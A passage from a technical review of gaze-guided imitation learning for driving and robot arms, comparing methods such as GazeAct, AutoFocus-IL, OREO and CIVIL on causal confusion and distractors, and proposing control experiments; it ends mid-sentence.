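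The ranking of the gaze methods was less stable. On seen routes, GABRIL combined with gaze-modulated dropout fell from 56.5 in the first study to 42.3 in the second, a larger drop than any method's gain over cloning in the first. On unseen routes, AGIL went from a tie with GABRIL to a lead of almost nine points. Gaze probably helped these policies drive, but neither study is large enough to show which way of using it is best.

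### A small test with a robot arm

Gong and colleagues also tested AutoFocus-IL on a real robot arm with one camera. The tasks were lifting a carrot and pulling a pot, each with and without irrelevant objects in the background. They trained a separate policy for each of the four set-ups on 100 demonstrations and ran each policy ten times.

| Task | Plain cloning | AutoFocus-IL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift carrot | 5/10 | 7/10 |
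| Lift carrot, with distractors | 1/10 | 7/10 |
| Pull pot | 2/10 | 8/10 |
| Pull pot, with distractors | 0/10 | 6/10 |

In total, AutoFocus-IL succeeded 28 times out of 40 and cloning 8 times. The paper calls this a 50% improvement, meaning 50 percentage points. Adding distractors reduced cloning's successes from 7 to 1 and AutoFocus-IL's from 15 to 13. The two methods differed more here in the share of successes they kept than they did anywhere in the driving test, although the numbers are small.

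The distractors were also present in training, so the test doesn't cover objects the policy has never encountered. It didn't include a gaze method because Gong and colleagues had no gaze recordings for the robot. They also had to train another detector for the robot's gripper, which the object detector couldn't find.

### Gaze in other driving systems

Other groups have used gaze to decide which parts of the road a network should process in detail. In *Periphery-Fovea Multi-Resolution Driving Model Guided by Human Attention*, Xia, Kim and colleagues (2020) combined a coarse view of the whole scene with a sharper view of the places where drivers would look. Biswas and colleagues report that gaze helped this model predict the car's speed in situations with pedestrians. The model was tested on recordings, so this result, like others from such tests, doesn't rule out causal confusion.

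AEGIS, from Zhuang and colleagues, is a driving system that learns by trial and error instead of imitation. A network trained on human drivers' gaze guides the policy's attention for the first 500 training steps, after which the policy learns from rewards alone. They trained it in one simulated town and tested it in another, with five training runs per method. In the new town, it succeeded in 62% of car-following trials and 65% of left turns, compared with 18% and 33% for the same network without gaze. A policy that first cloned the human drivers and then learned from rewards succeeded in 46% of car-following trials and 23% of left turns.

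These are large gains in an unfamiliar place, though the results varied a lot between runs. They don't carry over directly to cloning because reward-based training, unlike cloning, penalises a policy when a spurious cue leads it into a collision. AEGIS also receives images in which each pixel shows only a category such as "road" or "vehicle", which removes many spurious cues before training starts. In a separate test with hidden pedestrians and cars, success averaged 75% with human gaze and 72% with maps derived from a network's own activity, so human gaze may not have been essential.

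FocusDrive, by Liu, Ke and colleagues, links attention to planning more explicitly by training a vision-language model to name an important object, point to its place in the image, and then write a plan and a path for the next four seconds. An annotator chose the important object in 13.1% of the training scenes, with suggestions from software. The planner didn't learn from recorded gaze. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, FocusDrive scored 88.9 out of 100, compared with 87.6 for a model that reasoned only in text. About half of this gain remained when the model wrote the object's position as ordinary coordinates.

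NAVSIM can't reveal the failure that de Haan and colleagues described. It scores one short path from each recorded scene, and other road users don't react to that path. The planner never receives the images that its own driving would produce, so it can't, for example, get stuck because it stopped earlier. CARLA is a better test in this respect.

### Cues that stay the same on every route

New routes change the buildings and road layout, and new weather changes the light. A policy that has learned to brake at a particular shopfront or shadow will lose points, so CARLA's unseen routes test for such spurious cues. But other correlations hold on nearly every route. Opposing traffic tends to start when the driver's own light turns green, and a stationary car usually stays stationary. Relying on these correlations helps a policy about as much on a new route as on an old one, and misleads it only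 when the usual pattern breaks.

Gaze could make this problem worse, because drivers also look at opposing traffic. If drivers watch the cars opposite while they wait, the contrastive loss trains the network to respond more strongly to those cars, and GABRIL encourages more activity there. A driver has good reason to watch those cars before turning across their path, but their movement is no reason to set off on red, and a gaze map looks the same in both cases. The rules for synthetic gaze rank oncoming vehicles last, well below traffic lights, but the researchers chose that ranking themselves rather than taking it from recorded human gaze.

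In the 2022 workshop paper, Biswas and colleagues planned to examine how their policies stop and start. The 2024 paper gives only overall driving scores and overlap with gaze, so it doesn't show whether gaze training made the car set off on red less often. Driving scores can also hide the problem, because some systems work around it with special rules, which can raise the score without changing what the policy relies on. For example, Biswas and colleagues describe how Transfuser makes the car creep forward if it hasn't moved for 55 seconds.

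Researchers can easily test for this cue in a simulator because they can control the lights and the traffic separately. They could keep the car's own light red for 200 trials, with the opposing cars moving in 100 and stopped in the other 100. If a policy sets off in 30 of the trials with moving cars and 4 of the trials with stopped cars, the movement accounts for about 26 of the 30 starts. Running these trials on policies trained with and without gaze, and checking how often the demonstrators looked at the opposing cars, would show whether gaze makes a policy rely on this cue less or more.

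## Testing robots with moved objects and added distractors

With a robot arm, researchers can keep the task and instruction the same while moving the target object or scattering others around it. This shows more directly than a new driving route whether a policy depends on irrelevant features. *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) describes a typical failure. With colourful objects scattered on the table, a policy that used a wrist camera often reached for the largest or most distinct object in view. If the right object was usually the most distinct one in the demonstrations, reaching for the most distinct object would have worked in most of them.

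### Gaze on the robot's own cameras

*GazeAct* has the most detailed comparison of robot policies trained with and without recorded gaze. Twenty people each demonstrated 40 tasks, 15 times per task, for a total of 12,000 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each, or roughly 100 hours. The tasks come from homes, kitchens, hospitals, laboratories and sports, and include opening a rice cooker and putting a pill in a pill case.

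The robot was an ALOHA system. While operators watched its camera feed, an eye tracker sampled their gaze 300 times a second. They could switch between a camera above the table and one on each of the robot's wrists, for example to survey the scene and then line up a grasp. A hardware trigger started and stopped the gaze and robot recordings together, and synchronised clocks matched each gaze sample to a camera frame.

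Software that used only depth and camera positions transferred gaze points to the other two cameras with an average error of 2.57 image patches. Matching visual details roughly halved that error. The dataset keeps the original gaze points, so other researchers can redo the transfer with better software.

The main experiments compared two versions of π0.5, a vision-language-action model, trained on the same demonstrations with and without the gaze loss. Both versions act on the current images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. They receive no earlier images and predict 50 actions at a time, so the copycat problem probably has little effect on the results.

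### Success when the scene changes

The researchers ran each version 100 times on each of 18 tasks with a real robot. Half of the trials used the set-up from the demonstrations. In the other half, the researchers moved the objects, changed how nearby things looked or added distractors that were not in the policy's training data. The table gives successes out of 50 for some of the tasks, and the share of its successes that each version kept when the scene changed.

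| Task | Familiar scene, no gaze | Familiar scene, gaze | Changed scene, no gaze | Changed scene, gaze | Retained, no gaze | Retained, gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put cup on plate | 25 | 37 | 14 | 27 | 56% | 73% |
| Put knife and fork in case | 14 | 20 | 8 | 15 | 57% | 75% |
| Open rice cooker | 34 | 41 | 21 | 30 | 62% | 73% |
| Pour into rice cooker | 41 | 44 | 37 | 40 | 90% | 91% |
| Put test tube on stand | 26 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 62% | 53% |
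| Turn on tap | 13 | 18 | 10 | 11 | 77% | 61% |
| Move tennis ball | 9 | 19 | 6 | 9 | 67% | 47% |
| All 18 tasks | 55.8% | 66.8% | 40.3% | 50.3% | 72% | 75% |

Gaze training helped almost as much in scenes that differed from the demonstrations as in familiar ones, raising success by 10 percentage points compared with 11. When both kinds of scene are combined, success rose in every task. Most of the single-task gains could be due to chance, but the average gain over 1,800 trials per version is unlikely to be.

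However, the policies remained almost as sensitive to the changes. The gap between familiar and changed scenes was 15.5 points without gaze and 16.5 points with it. The share of performance retained in changed scenes rose only from 72% to 75%. If both versions retained the same share, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about half the time. The version with gaze retained more in 12 of the 18 tasks, which could also easily happen by chance.

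The calculation used for GABRIL's Atari scores also splits this gain into two factors. In changed scenes, the policy with gaze succeeded 1.25 times as often as the one without. In familiar scenes it succeeded 1.20 times as often, and it kept 1.04 times as large a share of its success rate when the scenes changed (1.20 × 1.04 ≈ 1.25). So most of its advantage in changed scenes was already present in familiar ones. It may be better at finding small objects and handles, which would help in both kinds of scene.

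These results don't rule out that gaze helps the policy ignore spurious cues, because the changed scenes test different abilities. Adding a distractor tests whether the policy responds to irrelevant objects. Moving the cup also tests whether the robot can reach and grasp in a new position, which it may fail to do even if it attends only to the cup. Gaze might help a lot with distractors and hardly at all with moved objects, but this wouldn't be visible in the combined figure. Separate counts for the three kinds of change would show whether the effect differs between them.

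### The weight of the gaze loss on a real robot

For six of the tasks, the researchers repeated the training with different weights on the gaze loss. Average success over all trials was 59.5% without the loss, 73.5% with a weight of 0.001, 58.0% with 0.01 and 38.0% with 10. The 0.001 weight gave the best results in all six tasks. A weight of 0.01 did slightly worse than no gaze loss in four tasks, and a weight of 10 did worse in all six.

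The best weight is the same as in Pani and Yang's simulated tasks, so the result is less likely to depend on one set-up. The 73.5% comes from the same trials as the main results, so using this test to choose the weight could inflate those results. But the 12 tasks left out of the test still gained 8.75 points on average, compared with 14 points for the six in it, so the choice of weight can't explain the whole gain.

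The paper doesn't report these results separately for familiar and changed scenes. Giving the gaze loss more weight might increase the share of its familiar-scene success that a robot keeps in changed scenes, while lowering its success overall. That would matter to an engineer who expects a cluttered workplace, and the trials needed to check it have already been run.

The gaze loss also raised the success rate of a second model, OpenVLA, from 45.2% to 55.7% on six tasks. On simulated tasks from LIBERO-Spatial, where the gaze data came from people watching demonstrations, success rose from 57.9% to 69.6%.

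### Cropping the image to the gaze point

A stricter way to keep distractors out is to give the policy only the part of the image around the gaze point. Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi introduced this for robot arms in *Using human gaze to improve robustness against irrelevant objects in robot manipulation tasks* (2020). An operator wearing a headset with an eye tracker controls the arm, and a network learns to predict the operator's gaze from the camera image. When the robot works alone, the system crops the image around the predicted gaze point. In *Memory-based gaze prediction in deep imitation learning for robot manipulation* (2022), the researchers recall their earlier finding that cloning without gaze failed when the task involved several objects.

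In the 2022 version, the crop is 64 by 64 pixels from a 256 by 256 image, or a sixteenth of its area. A distractor outside the crop can't affect the action directly. The policy also receives the gaze coordinates, which specify where the crop lies in the scene. A masked image shows this only indirectly. The gaze network outputs eight Gaussians instead of a single point, so it can represent two possible targets, such as two apples, and pick the more likely one.

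The robot's success then depends on the gaze predictor, and the 2022 experiment shows one relying on a spurious cue. The robot had to move a green toy apple from one plate to another, then put a red apple on the plate where the green one had been. A predictor that received only the current image had no record of which plate that was. On recorded demonstrations, it eventually found the right plate by following the arm, which the operator was already moving there. When the robot acted on its own, the arm's movement depended on the predicted gaze, so there was no correct movement to follow. As in the brake light example, the predictor used an effect of the operator's decision in place of its cause.

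Giving the predictor earlier images solved much of the problem. The robot put the red apple on the right plate in 66.7% of 21 trials with them, compared with 33.3% without. But using earlier images also caused a new difficulty, because the arm slowed down while grasping and filled the image history with nearly identical frames that the demonstrations didn't contain. The researchers had to remove those frames from the input.

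*Multi-task real-robot data with gaze attention for dual-arm fine manipulation* (Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2024) applied cropping to 224,000 short demonstrations, totalling 150 hours. The robot picked up coins, opened pencil cases and folded handkerchiefs. In a comparison over 26 tasks, a policy that received a sharp crop did better than one that received the whole image at low resolution. This comparison doesn't show why the crop helped. An error of a few millimetres can make the robot fail to grasp a small bolt, so the extra detail may matter more than the removal of distractors.

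Their tests with different lighting and tablecloths are more informative about changes in the scene. One policy was trained on many tasks together and the others on a single task each, and all of them used gaze and cropping. The policy trained on many tasks performed only slightly worse under the most difficult lighting and stayed fairly consistent across tablecloths, while the performance of the single-task policies dropped sharply in both tests. The larger and more varied training data therefore made the policy robust where cropping alone had not, as Spencer and colleagues' account of causal confusion would predict.

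Cropping also can't remove a change in lighting, because lighting changes how the object itself looks. *ActGaze* (2026), which trains a robot to choose its own gaze points, found the same limit in a Lego assembly task. Under a strong lamp, the policies with and without gaze each succeeded 11 times out of 20. With extra bricks scattered around the target, the policy with gaze succeeded 15 times out of 20 and the one without succeeded 13 times, a difference that could be chance.

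A crop can also leave out something the policy needs. Kim and colleagues' robot often had to use a particular hand, but the crop around a nut may show neither hand, so they had to pass the instruction to a later part of the network as well. Folding a T-shirt failed completely because the shirt reached the edges of the camera's view, where the eye tracker was inaccurate and the predictor learned the wrong places. Even when the crop is right, a learned motion may not fit a moved object's new position. In *Enhancing Reusability of Learned Skills for Robot Manipulation via Gaze and Bottleneck*, Takizawa, Karino and colleagues (2025) designed a gaze method to reuse learned motions when objects have moved.

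### Sharp in the centre, coarse at the edges

*Look, Focus, Act* keeps the whole scene but shows most of it coarsely, a technique called foveation. The method divides the image into 20 patches, which are small near the gaze point and larger further out. A uniform grid with equally fine patches needs 324, so foveation cuts the computation for processing the image by 94%. A small distractor at the edge of the scene remains in the input, but with little detail.

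The researchers trained policies on six simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each. They then added distractors that were not in the demonstrations, placing small objects of various colours and shapes near the ones the robot had to handle. One foveated policy used a separate gaze predictor, and another predicted its next gaze point along with its actions. The table shows the published success rates, averaged over the six tasks, for policies whose image network was pretrained on ordinary photographs.

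| How the policy receives the image | No distractors | Distractors | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 324 equal patches | 69.5% | 45.3% | 65% |
| 20 equal patches | 66.3% | 36.0% | 54% |
| Foveated, separate gaze predictor | 73.8% | 50.5% | 68% |
| Foveated, gaze predicted with actions | 62.7% | 50.2% | 80% |

The paper concludes that foveation makes policies more robust to distractors. But the version with a separate predictor mostly gave higher success both with and without distractors, so its results look more like those from *GazeAct*. It led the fine uniform grid by about 4 points without distractors and 5 points with them, and it kept only a slightly larger share of its success when distractors were added. Without pretraining, the leads were 22 and 19 points.

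The failures seem to come mainly from the separate gaze predictor. The researchers note that distractors can pull its predicted gaze away from the right place, particularly when the robot pours from a test tube. In that task, success fell from 92% to 30%, slightly below the uniform grid's 32%. Success fell less, from 80% to 46%, for the version that predicts gaze along with actions. Its gaze follows from the movement already under way, so a new object may be less likely to attract it. But this version had trouble hanging a package on a small hook, because the hook was in the coarse part of the image when the gaze had to move there.

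All of these simulated figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of ten evaluations during training. On a real robot, the researchers tested only the final policies, with 50 trials per condition on each of two tasks. Adding distractors reduced the uniform grid's successes from 44 to 33 out of 100 trials, and those of the foveated policy with a separate predictor from 40 to 35. The foveated policy's drop was smaller, but its lead of two successes with distractors is too small to show that it works better in clutter.

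*EyeRobot 2.0*, where the robot also learns to direct its own gaze, reports the same dependence in a real scene with distractors. The robot reached for the correct object when it was looking at it, and most of its misses happened when it looked in the wrong place. In a task with a marker pen, it sometimes kept looking at a pencil pouch that had always been roughly straight ahead during data collection. If someone moved the pouch, which had no part in the task, the robot's gaze might move too.

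### Where people look with different devices

Most of these robot recordings come from people who controlled a distant arm or watched through a camera. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* tested whether these setups change people's gaze. Sixteen people, in two groups of eight, picked up a fork or spoon and placed it in a cup or on a knife rest. One group used their bare hands, a hand-held robot gripper, an ALOHA control arm used directly as a tool, and the full system, in which the control arm moves a separate robot. The other group always used their own hands, but in two conditions they saw the scene through a headset, either from their own viewpoint or from above.

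For each attempt, the researchers measured whether the person's gaze was on average closer to the goal than to the hand or gripper. The goal was the fork during picking and the cup during placing. People looked at the goal least when they controlled the separate robot. During picking, they looked at it significantly less than with any other device in their group, and during placing, significantly less than with their bare hands or the control arm alone. In the other group, people looked more towards the hand when they saw the scene from above than when they saw it from their own position.

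This is probably because people can feel where their own hand is but have to watch a robot's gripper to know what it is doing. Gaze on the gripper is much less useful to the robot, which already receives its own joint positions. The gripper's position in the image is also largely a result of earlier actions, so a policy that attends to it may learn to continue a movement instead of finding the fork.

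To measure the effect on policies, the researchers trained a separate gaze predictor on recordings from each of the four devices in the first group. They applied all four to the same demonstrations from the full robot system, so only the source of the gaze differed. In the training images, they kept the area around the predicted gaze point and blended the rest with random fractal patterns. The patterns make the background unreliable during training, much as gaze-modulated dropout does inside the network. When the policy runs, it receives ordinary images.

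The table gives successes out of 16 for picking up the fork and placing it in the cup, which the researchers tested separately.

| Source of the gaze | Pick, familiar | Place, familiar | Pick, distractors | Place, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 7 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| Bare hands | 12 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Hand-held gripper | 12 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Control arm alone | 6 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Control arm and separate robot | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

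Gaze from people using their bare hands gave the best result in three of the four columns and nearly the best in the other. With distractors, the policy using this gaze succeeded in 24 of 32 trials, compared with 9 for the policy without gaze. These totals were 86% and 41%, respectively, of each policy's successes in familiar scenes. The gain from gaze grew when the scene changed, unlike in *GazeAct*, so this is the clearest sign in robot manipulation that gaze can reduce sensitivity to distractors. However, the result comes from one task and few trials.

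The random patterns may account for some of the resistance to distractors. Training with them is itself a way to make networks robust, and the policy without gaze trained without them. The results for the control arm alone fit this explanation. Its policy had fewer successes than the one without gaze in familiar scenes (16 to 22) but more with distractors (13 to 9). The patterns can't explain the differences between devices, though, because all four gaze policies trained with them.

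Gaze from people controlling the separate robot gave worse results than no gaze in every column, and the policy trained with it never picked up the fork. Gaze recorded with the hand-held gripper helped with picking but made placing much worse. A wrong gaze map is especially harmful in this method because the training images then hide the object the policy should learn to find.

This seems to conflict with *GazeAct*, whose operators also controlled a separate ALOHA robot, but where using their gaze still improved performance on every task. One difference is that *GazeAct*'s gaze loss has a weight of only 0.001, so the recorded actions can override it. Another is that its operators could switch to a wrist camera, where the gripper and the object are close together and gaze on one covers much of the other. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters, but an engineer who plans to crop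 or blend images has more reason to worry about the recording device than one who uses a gaze loss with a small weight.

Engineers can get better gaze data in two inexpensive ways. They can record gaze separately from actions, since the best gaze predictor learned from people using their bare hands and still worked on images of the robot. They can also ask operators to look at the object while picking it up and at the destination while placing it. This instruction moved people's gaze towards the goal in both groups, though the headset group also found the work more demanding. The researchers trained their policies only on gaze recorded without the instruction, so it is unknown whether the instruction would make gaze recorded with the separate robot useful for training.

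## Checking whether the gain comes from human gaze

Adding human gaze to a policy's training may improve the policy for reasons other than the gaze itself. The method may add parameters to the network. It may act as regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. Or it may favour moving or central objects, which people tend to look at. To test these explanations, researchers replace the gaze with something else and keep the rest of the method the same.

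### A second pathway without gaze

AGIL processes a masked copy of the image in a second pathway, so its policy has more parameters than one trained by plain cloning. Saran and colleagues trained the same network with the ordinary image in both pathways. The table gives the gains over plain cloning in 20 Atari games. The averages are as published, and the medians were calculated from the published scores.

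| Second pathway receives | Average, 15 minutes of data | Median, 15 minutes | Average, 300 minutes | Median, 300 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 1.0% | −0.3% | 28.4% | 14% |
| Image masked by gaze | 10.1% | 7.8% | 52.3% | 9% |

Judging by average gains, the extra parameters account for about a tenth of AGIL's improvement with 15 minutes of data and just over half of it with 300. Most of the remaining difference at 300 minutes comes from Venture, where plain cloning scored 73, AGIL 330 and the control 43. Excluding Venture, the average gain is 36.6% for AGIL and 32.1% for the control. With 300 minutes of data, AGIL beat the control in nine games, lost in ten and tied in one. With 15 minutes, it won ten and lost nine. So there is little sign that gaze itself helped in a typical game.

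CGL avoids this problem because it doesn't make the policy larger. With 300 minutes of data, it beat the two-pathway control in 15 of the 20 games. However, CGL was tuned for each game, while the control was not.

### Motion in place of gaze

A program can find moving objects without an eye tracker. To test whether motion could replace human gaze, Saran and colleagues took the version of CGL that infers actions from video and swapped its gaze maps for motion maps. Each motion map is the difference between the first and last of four consecutive frames. They tried the same nine weights for both kinds of map.

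With 15 minutes of data, the average gain over the same method without either map was 134.3% for motion and 160.9% for gaze. With 300 minutes, the gains were 212.9% for motion and 343.6% for gaze. Centipede accounts for the whole difference at 300 minutes. Gaze raised the score in that game by 4,460%, and motion raised it by 1,894%. Over the other 16 games where both gains can be calculated, motion and gaze both average 108%. With 15 minutes of data, motion is slightly ahead without Centipede and River Raid, at 125% to 120%.

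With 300 minutes of data, gaze beat motion in four games, lost in six and tied in ten. In the tied games, the standard errors are also identical. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, both methods scored exactly 210 points in all 30 episodes. The policies probably played the same way, perhaps by repeating one action, so these games can't show which map is better. Gaze beat motion with both amounts of data only in Berzerk, Centipede and River Raid.

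These tests did not plant a cue on the screen, such as a symbol for the player's previous action. With such a cue, motion would be a riskier substitute for gaze. The symbol changes whenever the player does something new, so it would appear in the motion map, as would a brake light coming on. Gaze recorded without the symbol on the screen would leave it out. Repeating the comparison with the symbol present would therefore reveal more about causal confusion than the original test did.

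### Uniform, central and predicted targets

Of the robot studies, *GazeAct* has the most informative experimental controls. It trained the same policy on six tasks with four different attention targets, and ran each version 100 times per task.

| Target for the policy's attention | Average success | Tasks with more successes than no gaze loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (no gaze loss) | 59.5% | – |
| Equal weight on every patch | 49.5% | 0 of 6 |
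| Centre of the image | 55.5% | 1 of 6 |
| Output of a gaze predictor | 67.2% | 6 of 6 |
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% | 6 of 6 |

The uniform and central targets lowered success, so the gain doesn't come from just any constraint on attention. In the highway driving tests, by contrast, a central blob gave most of the benefit of gaze. The difference makes sense because a cup can be anywhere on a table.

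Without an eye tracker, the gaze predictor produced 55% of the gain that recorded gaze produced. Recorded gaze was better in every task, by 4 to 10 percentage points. Chance differences between trials would produce an average gap this large less than 2% of the time, but this calculation doesn't include variation between training runs.

The paper doesn't report tuning the weight of the loss separately for each target. This could matter, since even with human gaze, success fell slightly below the baseline at ten times the best weight. A smaller weight might have made the uniform and central targets harmless, but as the weight approaches zero, success should only return to the baseline of about 59.5%. Tuning seems more likely to narrow the gap in success between predicted and recorded gaze.

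A uniform target is also a rather weak control, because it directs most of the policy's attention to bare table. A human gaze map from the wrong moment would be a better control, because it would be as concentrated as the correctly timed map. The results also combine familiar and changed scenes, so they show that human gaze raises success but not that it makes a policy less sensitive to distractors.

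### Training robots on synthetic gaze

In their March 2026 study, Pani and Yang, who also worked on *GazeAct*, trained policies entirely on predicted gaze. Most of their tests used π0, an earlier version of *GazeAct*'s main model. The table gives success rates at the end of training.

| Test | No gaze loss | Synthetic gaze |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, four sets of simulated tasks | 82.0% | 90.8% |
| LIBERO, with OpenVLA instead of π0 | 68.5% | 74.2% |
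| Simulated ALOHA robot, transfer a cube | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Simulated ALOHA robot, insert a peg | 15.0% | 18.8% |
| Real robot, place a cube on a plate | 32% | 44% |
| Real robot, place a cup in a container | 64% | 72% |
| Real robot, place several cups in a container | 30% | 40% |

Synthetic gaze helped in every row, but the gains within a row can be uneven. In LIBERO-Spatial, a set of tasks that vary where an object starts, the average success rate rose by 9.6 points. About half of that came from one starting place, next to a plate, where success went from 50% to 100%. Success didn't change for four of the ten places and fell for two.

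Pani and Yang also changed the lighting or added camera noise in three of the LIBERO sets. Averaged over those sets, new lighting lowered the success rate from 87.3% to 80.7% without gaze and from 95.1% to 90.5% with it. Camera noise lowered it to 82.5% without gaze and 91.2% with it. The policies with gaze therefore kept a slightly larger share of their original success rate, 95% compared with 92% under new lighting and 96% compared with 95% under noise.

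Their claim of greater robustness is fair for image quality, but the result isn't evidence about causal confusion, because neither change separates a spurious cue from the correct action. For example, if a policy has learned to reach for the largest object, that object is still the largest in dimmer light.

AutoFocus-IL's machine-made maps also did at least as well as recorded gaze in simulated driving, so an engineer who wants a higher success rate may not need an eye tracker.

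### Hiding objects at random

OREO, from Park and colleagues, uses no information about what matters. It first trains a network to compress each image into a grid of codes, chosen from a list of 512. Things that look alike, such as the two paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. While training the policy, OREO then switches off each code at random, with probability p = 0.5. If $q(i)$ is the code at position i in the grid, the mask there is:

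$$M_i = m_{q(i)}, \qquad m_k \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-p)$$

Ordinary dropout switches off features independently, so the policy can often still recognise the planted symbol from the features that remain. OREO can remove the whole symbol at once, so the policy has to learn to predict the action without it. OREO may also remove the ball, but the policy can learn from the many other frames where the ball remains.

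The table compares OREO with dropout and with DropBlock, which switches off square blocks of features at random positions. The Atari scores are averages over 27 games, scaled so that random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. The CARLA scores are average success rates over four kinds of driving task, for policies trained on 150 demonstrations.

| Method | Atari, planted cue | Atari, no planted cue | CARLA |
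|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 73.2% | 82.0% | 38% |
| Dropout | 79.0% | 91.5% | 49% |
| DropBlock | 91.7% | 99.0% | 42% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 114.9% | 56% |

OREO did best in all three tests, but simpler regularisation methods, DropBlock in Atari and ordinary dropout in CARLA, achieved more than half of its gain over behavioural cloning. A gaze method should therefore have to beat a well-regularised policy, not just plain behavioural cloning.

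OREO's gain in Atari was also almost the same with the planted cue (32 points) as without it (33 points), which fits its unremarkable retained score in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' comparison. Park and colleagues describe OREO's aim as making the policy attend evenly to all objects. Giving every object equal weight is very different from giving every patch of the image equal weight, which may explain why OREO helped while *GazeAct*'s uniform target did harm.

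### Asking people to mark what matters

If gaze is meant to reveal why someone acted, one could ask them instead. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people stick small printed markers on important objects and talk about the task while demonstrating it. For example, a person might mark a coffee machine and say "pick up the cup". Software then finds the marked or named objects and blacks out everything else in the image.

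Training has two stages. First, an encoder f learns to extract features from the masked images y′, and a policy learns to act on those features. Some of the features also have to match the positions of the markers. Then a second encoder c learns to produce the same features from the full images y, given the robot's joint state x:

$$\mathcal{L}_{causal} = \sum \| f(x, y') - c(x, y) \|^2$$

The robot uses only the second encoder when it works alone, so it needs no markers or speech. Software paints the markers out of the training images so that they don't become spurious cues.

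If people name what they act on instead of having their gaze recorded, they can leave out things they look at for no good reason and include things they notice only briefly. For example, a driver could name the traffic light but not the brake light. But people have to know what they are acting on, and they may forget something they use without thinking.

Dai and colleagues tested CIVIL on a real robot in scenes with misleading objects. In one task, a yellow cup always stood behind the red button during training, and in another, a bowl always stood in front of the cup the robot had to pick up. The test scenes broke these patterns. In all four tasks, CIVIL did better than two other methods that use information about the relevant objects, but this test had no plain cloning baseline.

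In a simulated picking task, the demonstrations showed a block only on the left or right of the table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the middle, while every other method succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL had also trained on extra images of random arrangements, labelled with the block's position but not with actions. Its encoder, unlike its policy, had therefore probably trained on images with the block in the middle.

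Dai and colleagues also compared CIVIL with plain cloning after equal teaching time, a control that would be useful in other studies. Ten people each had five minutes to use markers and speech to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, and five minutes to teach it without them. They gave about nine demonstrations with the extra information and eleven without. The researchers then trained each method on about seven minutes of pooled data. CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of trials and cloning in about 40%, a large gap, though there were only 27 trials per method. None of these comparisons included gaze, so it's unclear whether the extra effort of marking objects gives better results than recording where people look.

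### When the wrong maps work just as well

The strongest warning about missing controls comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. These models often guess from the question alone. If most bananas in training pictures are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" to any question about a banana's colour without using the picture. To expose this, researchers built VQA-CP, a dataset whose usual answers differ between training and testing.

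Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to correct the problem by making the model's answer depend more on the image regions that people consider relevant. HINT uses human attention maps from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), which collected them without an eye tracker by showing people a blurred picture and having them sharpen the parts they needed to answer the question. SCR can use people's written explanations instead.

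Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, trained both methods on wrong maps. Some reversed the human scores, so that the least relevant regions became the most important, and others were random. The original model's test accuracy was 40.1%.

| Regions the model learned to rely on | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Those people considered relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
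| Those people considered irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The wrong maps worked as well as the right ones, with no statistically significant difference between them. On about 90% of questions, models trained on different maps were either both right or both wrong. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the gain came from regularisation. Both methods made the model fit its training data less well, so it relied less on the usual answers, which happened to be wrong in the test.

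To check this, they dropped the maps altogether and added a penalty for giving any answer a high score, even the correct one:

$$\mathcal{L} = BCE(P, a) + BCE(P, 0)$$

Here P holds the model's scores for all possible answers, a is the correct answer, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of error. Applying the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9%. On a related dataset where the usual answers stay the same, HINT, SCR and the penalty all lowered accuracy.

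The human maps had some effect on which regions the models relied on. The most influential region was among the three most relevant for 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. Both figures were higher than with the wrong maps, but accuracy was not. A closer match between a policy's attention and human gaze is therefore not evidence that the match caused a higher score.

Shrestha and colleagues' result doesn't carry over directly to driving. Their spurious cue is in the words of the question, where no image map can exclude it, whereas a gaze map can exclude a brake light. Their wrong maps also helped, while *GazeAct*'s uniform and central targets did harm. But anyone who tests a gaze method on unfamiliar routes or scenes could still mistake regularisation for better attention.

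In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) replied that human maps can help if training uses them differently. Their method trains a model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to give low-confidence answers when those regions are missing, and to keep its answer when unimportant regions change. It also trains the model's explanations to match the human maps. They report higher accuracy than strong baselines, both on data like the training data and on shifted data.

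The requirement to keep the same answer is close to Banayeeanzade and colleagues' definition of a robust policy, and a driving policy could be trained to meet it too. If the driver never looked at the dashboard, changing the dashboard shouldn't change the steering. Unlike a gaze loss on one layer, this requirement acts on the policy's output, but it would also teach the policy to ignore a mirror the driver checked a moment earlier.

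*Deep Neural Networks for Visual Reasoning* (2022) describes a method that needs no human maps. It guides attention by matching words in the question to regions of the picture. On the ordinary version of the dataset, it raised accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points and did better than HINT and SCR.

### Controls for a convincing study

A study that credits human gaze with reducing causal confusion should train several versions of the same policy on the same demonstrations.

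| Version | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Gaze maps shuffled between frames | Any map of the same shape would help |
| One fixed map at the centre | Ignoring the edges of the image is enough |
| Ordinary images in place of gaze, with equal parameters | A larger network is enough |
| Dropout or OREO, without gaze | Regularisation is enough |
| Predicted gaze | The demonstrator's own gaze adds nothing |

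Shuffling keeps the width and typical position of the maps but breaks their connection with the image. The maps should come from different recordings, because neighbouring frames have almost the same gaze. With a KL gaze loss, a shuffled map tells the network nothing about the current image, so the lowest average loss comes from matching the average map:

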